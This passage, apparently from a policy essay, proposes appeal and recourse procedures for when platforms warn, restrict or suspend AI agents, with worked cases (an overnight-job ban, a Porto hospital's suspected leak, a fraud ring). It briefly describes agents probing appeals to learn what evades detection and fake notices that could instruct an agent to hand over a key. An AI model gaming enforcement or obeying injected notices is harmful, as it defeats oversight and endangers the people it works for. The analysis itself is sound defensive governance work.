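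Identity checks make it harder to run a thousand accounts and can stop a thief from appealing in the owner's name. But they shut out people without accepted documents, people with good reason to stay anonymous, and volunteer projects with no legal representative. They can't prove that an agent behaved well, since a fraudster may own a genuine passport. An enforcer could accept other proof that someone controls an account, such as a signing key or an old payment receipt.

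Limits on repeat appeals are easier to justify. Suppose each review restores 80% of innocent appellants and 2% of guilty ones, and successive reviewers judge independently. A second appeal raises an innocent appellant's chance of being restored to 96% and a guilty one's to about 4%. With 35 appeals, a guilty appellant would have a roughly even chance of being restored. Allowing one further appeal to a different reviewer, plus another if new evidence appears, would catch most errors without giving abusers unlimited tries. Limiting the number of complaints per customer would be much less fair, because it would most restrict the company with 500 agents.

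### What a winner should get back

A successful appeal should restore everything the sanction took away. In *Antigravity unban appeal*, a Google subscriber reported that Gemini worked again after an appeal, but Antigravity still failed on every prompt. The user suspected a hidden restriction, although the timeouts in the log might have had an ordinary technical cause. Either way, the enforcer should check that the agent can complete a task before closing the case. It should also look for secondary sanctions, such as those Ed Andersen said followed his Google payments freeze.

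The marketplace could correct its record without deleting the gift-card orders, which are evidence that could help other victims. It could replace "fraud" with "hijacked agent, account holder cleared" and stop its detector from counting the incident against the workshop. Törnberg suggests a similar approach for the scientific record, which should distinguish the fact that a paper was published from the current standing of its claims.

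Deleted data is harder to restore than access. Meta's notice to Hanson said it would permanently delete all her information. An enforcer should not delete data until every deadline for a challenge has passed, and should let the principal download stored work in the meantime unless the files themselves are dangerous. Refunding fees is simpler but rarely makes up for the loss. Two weeks' refund on Google's $250 plan would be about $117, while a firm losing $2,000 a day would lose $28,000 over the same period.

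Full compensation would require the enforcer to investigate every customer's lost profits, which many contracts exclude. A fixed payment would be easier to administer. If Anthropic had paid $50 for each of the 42,000 bans it reversed, it would have paid $2.1 million for the half-year. A $50 payment would not cover a serious business loss, but it would make the company bear part of the cost of its mistakes. It might also make the company's own reviewers reluctant to admit mistakes, so an outside body should be able to award the payment. A daily credit for late reviews would not discourage reviewers in this way, because the company would owe it whatever the result.

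### Flags that survive a successful appeal

Winning an appeal to one enforcer may not end blocks by others. Suppose the marketplace shared its fraud flag with 20 services and clears the workshop today. Twelve of them look up the flag whenever the workshop places an order, so they will accept the workshop immediately. Five download an updated list once a week and will accept it within a week. The other three copied the flag into their own records and may block the workshop for years.

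Email operators have long had the same difficulty. Mail servers check blocklists of addresses that send spam, such as those of the anti-spam organisation Spamhaus. When the list's operator removes an address, servers that check the live list usually receive the update within hours. But a company that has copied the address into a private list may keep rejecting its mail, and large email services also keep their own reputation scores, which blocklist operators cannot change. The address's owner then has to find and persuade each of these companies and services.

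A further complication is that AI agents' scores often feed into one another. If one of the three services keeps blocking the workshop and reports the block to a shared reputation system, the marketplace's detector might treat the report as new evidence and suspend the account again. The services would appear to agree independently, although all were repeating one mistake. To prevent this, every shared flag should include a reference to the original decision and an expiry date. Recipients should delete the flag if the sender withdraws that decision.

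Some laws already require enforcers to pass on corrections. Under Article 19 of the GDPR, a company that corrects personal data must tell everyone it gave the data to, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. US credit reporting law lets consumers require a credit bureau to notify recent recipients after it deletes an inaccurate item, and limits when the bureau can put the item back. Both laws protect people rather than companies, so a firm with 500 agents would need similar terms in its contract. Neither law could remove a bad rating from a blockchain registry where only the reviewer can revoke it.

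### Conditional return and fresh identities

Sometimes the sanction was right but the principal has since fixed the problem. TSPA describes the same situation with spam websites, which an owner can clean up, replace or sell. If a search engine never restores such a site, it may punish an innocent buyer, but if it does restore the site, the owner can put the spam back the next day.

An enforcer can deal with this by asking for a specific repair, testing it and then monitoring the agent during a probation period. Probation should be measured in tasks rather than days. If the agent misbehaved once in every 200 tasks on average before the repair, and the repair didn't work, it would have a 95% chance of misbehaving again within about 600 tasks. An agent that completes 20 tasks a day would therefore need a month of probation, and one that completes 600 would need a day. Abusers can behave well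 until probation ends, so the enforcer should permanently limit permissions the agent doesn't need, such as buying gift cards.

Conditions should not require a false confession. An innocent person in a hurry would probably tick the box on a form like the one Google's users described. The workshop should be able to accept a spending limit today while still contesting the fraud finding.

An abusive operator may prefer to open a new account rather than appeal. Törnberg points out that agents can be copied, replaced or run under changing identities, which makes sanctions harder to enforce. He would hold identifiable people or organisations accountable, with records of what their agents did and which models they used. Leibo and colleagues argue that an agent needs a stable "address", such as an entry in a register or a cryptographic identity, before anyone can sanction it. But a cryptographic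 identity alone won't stop an operator from creating another.

The operator's incentive to open another account depends on how much each one earns before the enforcer catches it. If a spam account earns $5 a day and lasts four days, opening another is profitable whenever it costs less than $20. A refundable deposit above that amount would remove the profit but also keep out some poor users. Restricting what new accounts can do has a similar effect but burdens honest newcomers. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick showed in 2001 that this burden is hard to avoid when new online identities are easy to get.

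Enforcers also look for returning abusers by matching cards, devices and addresses. This can catch an innocent colleague who shares an office connection, or a principal who opened a second account because the first appeal took too long. The second account may break a rule against evading suspensions, but if the first suspension was wrong, the enforcer should normally lift the suspensions on both accounts.

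### Finding everyone hit by the same fault

A successful appeal is also evidence about other cases. According to TSPA, platforms rarely recheck old penalties when a policy changes, because there are too many, but they often recheck decisions that attract publicity. After hackers seized her Meta accounts, Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, lost them over alleged child exploitation material. She sent identity documents, complained to a regulator and wrote to Meta employees, but nothing worked until the Times intervened. Other victims of the same kind of attack may not have had a reporter's help.

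Suppose an appeal reveals a faulty fingerprint rule that suspended 3,000 accounts. If 3.5% of the owners appealed, as at Anthropic, 2,895 did not. The enforcer could check 100 of their accounts at random. If 95 of those owners were innocent, it should restore the whole group at once, perhaps with temporary limits, and look for the few abusers afterwards. If only five were innocent, it should review the cases individually, which would take about 720 hours at 15 minutes each. It can do either only if it recorded which rule and software version caused each suspension.

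The search for other affected users has to be based on what caused the mistake. If a user broke a rule on the advice of a support agent, the search should include others who received the same advice. In the workshop's case, it should include firms whose agents visited the same review site or sent gift cards to the same email address, even if different detectors suspended them.

An enforcer may prefer to settle with the person who complained without correcting the same error for others. In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) studied 43 cases in which people challenged AI systems or the organisations behind them, and found that victories were often partial or reversible. They chose well-documented disputes, so the pattern may not hold for routine appeals. They advise challengers to treat carrying out a decision as a separate stage that needs continued pressure.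 A small firm can rarely keep up that pressure alone once its own account is back, so the enforcer should have to search for other affected accounts, and an outside body should be able to ask how many it checked and how many it restored.

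## A complete recourse procedure, tested on three cases

To correct its mistakes and find everyone they affected, an enforcer has to start well before anyone appeals. The procedure below therefore runs from the first flag to the final decision. It would suit a marketplace, a model provider or any other enforcer that knows which account an agent uses. Its deadlines and thresholds are proposals, and an enforcer with good data on its own errors should adjust them.

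### Warn, restrict or suspend

The enforcer first picks one of three tiers, weighing the harm it fears against the loss the sanction would impose on an innocent principal.

| Tier | When it applies | What the enforcer may do at once | Proposed threshold, and why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn | The harm is small, or money can repair it | Send a warning, and slow the agent if it is overloading the service | One flag, because a mistaken warning costs little |
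| Restrict | One function could do serious harm, and the enforcer can block it separately | Block that function only | One flag from a detector that is right at least 20% of the time, which is enough if the feared harm is four times the loss |
| Suspend | The harm would be serious and hard to reverse, and blocking one function might not prevent it | Stop the agent, but let people keep logging in | Two independent signals, or one that an employee checks within an hour, because a single detector can be wrong more often than right |

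*ARC-2* (Eide and Holt, 2026) proposes a similar scale for robots. It argues that when a fault is rare, every rule for detecting it will raise many false alarms, so an unreliable alarm should trigger only a mild response. It also quarantines a single bad reading until a second reading or a check of the first one's source confirms it. If every bad reading counted forever, faulty sensors would eventually strip a long-serving robot of all its permissions. The same could happen to an agent that works for years under an imperfect detector. A flag that nobody confirms should therefore expire after 30 days, which is long enough for a monthly pattern to show up.

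A deployer can challenge both the accusation and the choice of tier, because enforcers will be tempted to treat every problem as an emergency.

### From the flag to the final decision

| Step | Who acts, and on what evidence | Proposed deadline, and why | If the deadline passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Record the flag | The enforcer saves the act, the signals, the rule and the software version | Immediately, because systems overwrite their logs | The enforcer can't rely on anything it failed to save |
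| 2. Send the notice | The enforcer writes to the account holder and any contact listed for the agent | Warn: 7 days before any sanction, to give a small firm a working week. Restrict or suspend: 10 minutes, so that software can redirect unfinished work | Warn: the 7 days start again. Restrict or suspend: the enforcer pays a daily credit |
| 3. Check a suspension | An employee looks at the signals, unless two independent ones already agree | One hour, which is enough time to open the logs | The suspension shrinks to the suspect function |
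| 4. Challenge | The principal, the deployer or someone the agent harmed sends evidence | Six months, as under the Digital Services Act, because some people find out late | The sanction stands, but the record says "unreviewed" and the case joins the random audits |
| 5. Internal review | A trained employee who had no part in the sanction compares both sides' records | Warn: 7 days, with no sanction meanwhile, since the harm is small. Restrict: 24 hours, because work stalls. Suspend: a live hearing within 24 hours, because the loss is greatest | Warn: no sanction. Restrict: the block lifts. Suspend: the suspension shrinks to the suspect function |
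| 6. Outside review | An independent body sees the whole record, including secret signals | Suspend: 7 days, in which a firm losing $2,000 a day loses $14,000. Other cases: 30 days, because less is at stake | A side that withheld evidence loses the point it would have settled. Any suspension shrinks to the suspect function |
| 7. Repair | The enforcer restores access, corrects its record and tells everyone who received the flag | 24 hours, because lifting a sanction often takes one command | The daily credit doubles |
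| 8. Search for others | The enforcer looks for accounts with the same cause | 14 days, to leave time for sampling | The outside body can order the enforcer to restore the whole group |

The daily credit equals one day's fees. If a hearing is late, the suspension is narrowed but not lifted, because a full release might return the account to a thief. The reviewer should be about 80% sure before closing an account permanently, since limits on the agent are usually enough.

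The two reviews resemble a design in *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026). The paper treats a finding that an agent caused harm as a claim that people can challenge within a set period, with an appeal to a slower and more trusted process.

### A notice for people and software

Shi and DiFranzo recommend that every challenge start from an identifier for the disputed action, so that a person doesn't have to reproduce the agent's whole history. Landau and colleagues add that a notice should explain what someone must present to contest the decision. The notice should also give the real reasons for the decision. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) warns government agencies against constructing explanations after a decision to discourage appeals.

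The example below is for an invented hospital in Porto. Its AI agent books scans and sends appointment letters through a regional exchange, a service that connects hospitals and clinics. The hospital's software uses the names in the left column to find each item, and the other columns are for people to read.

| Field | What it tells the deployer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `case_id` | The reference for all correspondence | RX-20270309-0017 |
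| `action_ids` | Which acts to look up in its own log | MSG-88120 to MSG-88431 (312 letters) |
| `agent` | The agent, version and account | Scheduling agent 4.2, account 5530 |
| `status` | Active, restricted, suspended, revoked or unknown | Suspended from 02:20 on 9 March 2027 |
| `tier_reason` | Why the enforcer chose this tier | Nobody can undo a data leak, and an outsider may control the agent |
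| `rule` | The clause and its version | Clause 8.3, 1 February 2027: send patient data only to approved recipients |
| `facts` | What happened, in plain words | At 02:14 the agent sent 312 letters with names and birth dates to an address missing from the hospital's approved list |
| `decided_by` | Software or a person, and any check to come | Software, on one signal; an employee will check by 03:20 |
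| `still_works` | What the sanction leaves alone | Staff logins and confirmed bookings |
| `unfinished` | Work the sanction interrupted | 41 booking requests, outcome unknown |
| `evidence_wanted` | What could change the decision | Proof of who controls the address, and the instruction to use it |
| `withheld` | What the enforcer is keeping back, and who can see it | The detector's settings; the outside body can see them |
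| `shared_with` | Who else received the flag, and when it expires | Nobody |
| `challenge` | Where to object, and until when | A telephone line and web form that need no login, until 9 September 2027 |
| `reviewers` | Who decides | The exchange's appeals desk, then the named outside body |
| `signature` | Proof that the enforcer sent the notice | The exchange's digital signature |

Most of the status words come from *OpenAgenet* (2026), a proposed infrastructure for connecting agents. Under that proposal, other services that see "unknown" should refuse high-risk actions until the status is clear. The notice leaves out patients' names to avoid spreading their data further. The hospital's software can read the `status` and `unfinished` fields and pass the bookings to staff within seconds. It should treat the free text only as information, because a criminal could send a fake notice telling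 the agent to hand over a key.

A deployer can answer such a notice only with records it already has. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, would require agents to log authorisations, access, timing, user confirmations, unusual outcomes and the responses of other systems. For this procedure, a deployer should keep:

- an action log that includes what the agent read, with an identifier for each action;
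- the agent's instructions and limits, with the date of every change;
- the versions of the model, settings and tools;
- a list of everyone and everything that holds a key, including forgotten fallback logins;
- any permission or advice from the enforcer's support desk;
- proof of control that works without the login, such as a payment receipt or separate key;
- a contact that somebody, or some software, watches at night;
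- a plan for finishing the agent's work by hand.

Six months of records would match the time allowed for a challenge, though the reviewer should expect less from a hobbyist.

### Two thousand accounts and an unclear rule

A model provider forbids "unattended use" of its coding subscription but doesn't define the phrase. At 09:00 on Monday 1 March 2027, while its servers are overloaded, its software suspends 2,000 accounts that ran scheduled jobs overnight. The provider has only one signal for each account, and by 10:00 no employee has checked any of them. The suspensions therefore narrow to cover only scheduled jobs, and the users can work by hand again.

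If people appeal at the rate they did at Anthropic, about 70 will challenge the decision. Suppose 52 dispute the rule and 18 say they never scheduled a job. Reviewing the 52 separately would take 13 hours at 15 minutes each, so one employee reviews them together. On Tuesday morning she finds a page on the provider's help site that recommends running long jobs overnight. She rules that users could not have known about the ban. The provider lifts the block for all 2,000 users, including the 1,930 who did not appeal, and removes the violation from their records. It can still slow heavy users down. On Wednesday it publishes a clearer rule, which takes effect on 17 March.

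The other 18 complaints point to a different fault. Although everyone has access again, the provider still searches for similar cases and finds that the software misread some users' time zones and mistook daytime work for overnight jobs. By 15 March, the provider has found 110 accounts with this error.

The procedure works less well if the employee, who works for the company that wrote the rule, decides that "unattended" is clear enough. The users would then wait up to 30 days for the outside body to rule. Google's amnesty in February 2026 was faster, although it gave nobody a hearing. The outside body should therefore have 7 days to decide any question that affects more than 100 accounts, because one ruling settles all their cases. Restoring all the accounts together also readmits any users who were reselling their access, and the provider would have to catch them again on other evidence.

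### A hospital agent and a suspected leak

The exchange suspends the Porto hospital's agent at 02:20 on Tuesday 9 March and sends the notice four minutes later. At 03:05 the exchange's on-call employee confirms that the address is not on the approved list. She can't tell whether an outsider controls the agent, so she keeps the suspension in place.

The hospital's first scheduler arrives at 06:30 and finds the 41 unfinished bookings in her queue. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) explains that such requests are hard to handle because some services can cancel a request, recognise a duplicate and report whether it went through, while others can do only some of these things. Booking again may give a patient two scanner slots, but waiting may leave the patient with none. The scheduler telephones the clinics and learns that 26 requests succeeded and 15 failed. Two of the failed requests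 were for scans at 07:30 that morning, and both patients miss them.

The hospital challenges the suspension at 10:00 and gets a hearing at 15:00. It produces a contract with a printing company, signed on 5 March, and an instruction of 8 March telling the agent to send letters there. Somebody forgot to add the company to the approved list. The reviewer finds that the hospital was careless but that no outsider was involved. Bookings resume at 15:40, and letters follow at 16:30, once the hospital has corrected the list. Staff have already made many of the refused bookings by hand, so the agent doesn't automatically repeat the requests that the exchange refused during the suspension. *OpenAgenet* takes the same precaution.

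The exchange was partly right, however, because twelve of the letters concerned patients of a partner clinic that had never agreed to share data with the printer. The printing company deletes those letters, and the clinic informs the patients. The clinic may also have to report the error to the data protection authority, normally within 72 hours under the GDPR. The exchange now records the case as "unlisted recipient, no theft", so the next detector won't flag the hospital for theft.

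Two patients missed their scans even though everyone met their deadlines. Preparation would have helped more than a faster hearing, because nobody at the hospital was awake to ask for one. Reid and colleagues recommend that organisations sharing a system agree beforehand on a joint response to a data leak. With a night contact at the printing company, the exchange's employee might have resolved the question at 03:05. The exchange could also redesign its booking function to carry only a patient number and a time. With that design, it could have blocked the letters and left the bookings running.

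### A fraud ring that appeals to learn

On Monday 15 March a marketplace blocks payouts to 600 seller accounts because its software has linked them to a fraud ring that takes money for goods and never sends the goods. The next day the marketplace receives 400 appeals. The ring's agents wrote 394 of these, each with a slightly different excuse, to find out which excuses work and what gave the accounts away. The other six came from six honest sellers who rent desks in an office the ring also uses.

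The procedure as it stands would fail here. At 15 minutes each, the appeals would take 100 hours, but the marketplace's five reviewers have only 40 hours between them before the deadline. They would decide 160 appeals. The other 240 blocks would lift automatically, however weak the ring's excuses were, and the ring could withdraw its money.

The procedure therefore needs an exception. If an enforcer can show the outside body that a batch of appeals probably comes from one source, the body should be able to extend the deadline to 72 hours, which gives five reviewers 120 working hours between them. The body would have to answer the request the same day, so that enforcers don't use the exception as a routine delay. The marketplace asks on Tuesday and gets until Friday. Its reviewers have only 20 spare hours in that time, enough for 80 appeals from everyone else.

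Deciding the ring's appeals one by one would also give information away. If reviewers mistakenly lift 2% of correct sanctions, the ring gets back about eight accounts and can compare them with the rest. The marketplace instead refuses all the appeals at the same moment on Friday 19 March, in identical words. It says the accounts appear connected to sales of goods that buyers never received, but doesn't say how it connected them. Reid and colleagues would likewise hide what triggers automatic limits on shared resources, so that agents can't game them.

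Secrecy in appeals has limited value, though. If the ring opened 1,000 accounts and lost nearly 600, it will probably learn more by comparing the accounts it lost with those it kept than from any refusal letter. This weakens the argument for giving honest sellers vague reasons.

The grouping hurts the six honest sellers most. The marketplace tells everyone who appeals that it has linked their appeal to others, and that delivery receipts and proof of a separate bank account will get them an individual review. Four of the six send these and regain their payouts on Thursday. The other two don't understand the message, and their appeals are rejected along with the ring's. The search for similar cases finds one of them on 26 March, but the other has already moved to a competitor.

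### Costs the cases leave out

A reviewer has to be on duty day and night, which takes 168 hours a week, or more than four full-time employees. Anthropic could afford that, but a registry run by volunteers could not. Small enforcers could share an on-call service, or they could give up the power to suspend agents on a single signal and block individual functions instead.

Even a 24-hour review is too slow for a declined payment or a three-hour rate limit. The procedure also depends on people seeing and understanding the notice, and most will probably still never reply.

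### How other proposals differ

Reid and colleagues suggest that organisations whose agents deal with one another write dispute terms into their shared agreement. For high-value commitments, the terms would name arbitrators, standards of evidence and a cancellation period. These terms are mainly for undoing a bad bargain, such as a purchase that one agent tricked another into making. Reid and colleagues accept that the terms work "only at human speed", and they don't propose specific deadlines. The tiered procedure deals with an enforcer that has already acted, so it limits how long the sanction can last during the dispute.

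Blycha and colleagues take part of their scheme from Colin Turnbull's 1961 account of the BaMbuti, hunters in the Congo's Ituri forest. A man called Cephu set his net in front of everyone else's to catch the game first. The band took the meat and ignored him for hours, but accepted him again when he joined the singing that night. In their version, an agent that sees a breach reports it. Once somebody has verified the breach, each organisation dealing with the offending agent reduces that agent's permissions in proportion, and restores them after the agent has made amends.

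The main difference is that their scheme waits for verification, while the tiered procedure can act on suspicion, which matters when an agent may be leaking data. But their software would also check each act in advance, and might have refused to send the hospital's letters to an unlisted address. Where ending an agent's authority would cause a large loss, they too would narrow its permissions instead. They are less definite about false accusations. Cephu's neighbours could see where he had put his net, but an agent's business partners may see only a report. The paper leaves the rate of false or collusive reports to be studied in simulations. But it notes that a wrongful restriction could make a principal break a contract, and proposes that both parties set limits on restrictions beforehand.

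Zhang and Xu would give an agent protected access to a platform once it has a certificate showing that it meets safety standards. A platform could still suspend it in an emergency, but only for a limited time and with logged technical reasons. In disputed or fixable cases, the agent would get notice, a chance to fix the problem, an appeal and a new assessment. This is close to the tiered procedure, but the protection depends on the certificate, which a hobbyist running OpenClaw may never get. Their division of liability also doesn't cover the hospital's mistake, because it makes account holders responsible for deliberate or knowing misuse, and the mistake was neither.

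Chandra and colleagues propose that the deployer post a bond, which goes to the people harmed if a finding of harm survives the challenge. The bond could compensate the 12 clinic patients, but it offers nothing to a deployer whose agent is stopped by mistake. They want a halt to be a pause with due process instead of an instant "kill switch". They also exclude irreversible harm from their design, and a data leak may well be irreversible.

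| Proposal | When an agent loses access | Who settles a dispute | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reid and colleagues | As the shared agreement provides | A named arbitrator | No deadlines |
| Blycha and colleagues | After verification of a breach | Software first, then the responsible person or a court | False reports |
| Zhang and Xu | After documented non-compliance, or at once in an emergency | An appeal process that the certification scheme provides | Uncertified agents |
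| Chandra and colleagues | When it leaves its certified limits or loses public support | A slower, more trusted process | Irreversible harm |
| Tiered procedure | On suspicion, in proportion to the feared harm | An employee, then an outside body | Staffing, and floods of appeals |

Google's Antigravity terms have come closer to this procedure since 1 December 2026, but their promise of an appeal would be more useful if it included a deadline. A suitable clause might read: "A trained employee will review your challenge within 24 hours. If we miss that deadline, we will lift the block and credit your account."

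### Contracts, standards and legislation

Any enforcer could already write the tiers, deadlines and credits into its contracts. A hospital or a company with 500 agents might be able to insist on them, but a hobbyist has to accept the standard terms. Chandra and colleagues expect that deployers won't voluntarily adopt a system that constrains them, and enforcers probably won't either. Chandra and colleagues see three realistic routes for their own scheme: a legal requirement, adoption by a cooperative whose members want the control, or a reduced version inside an AI laboratory. A marketplace owned by its sellers is one cooperative that might adopt the tiered procedure.

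The notice needs an industry standard more than a law. A deployer whose agents use 12 services shouldn't have to write software for 12 formats. Shared flags can also expire reliably only if every recipient reads the expiry date the same way. Reid and colleagues warn that agent companies may adopt different standards, or implement the same one differently. The standard would therefore need a public test of whether one company's software can read another's notices.

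Legislation is needed to make outside review binding on the enforcer and to give recourse to people who have no contract with it, such as a traveller whose booking agent an airline blocks. It could also decide who runs the review body. Zhang and Xu consider the same question about who should certify agents. A platform knows its own systems but may favour its own products, and a government agency may be too slow. They think independent experts under public oversight best separate the technical judgment from the platform's interests, especially where the platform competes with the agent's provider. A central register of agents would also need legislation to affect people outside the contract. Blycha and colleagues note that only a statute can decide whether recording an agent's loss of authority in the register counts as notice to them.

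Landau and colleagues recommend testing the means of challenging an automated system on realistic cases before launch, without leaving anyone in the test worse off than under the old system. An enforcer could take 200 past suspensions, including some it later reversed, and send the new notice to the deployers involved. It could then count how many deployers understood what to send, how many cases its staff decided within 24 hours, and how often the staff reached a different result.
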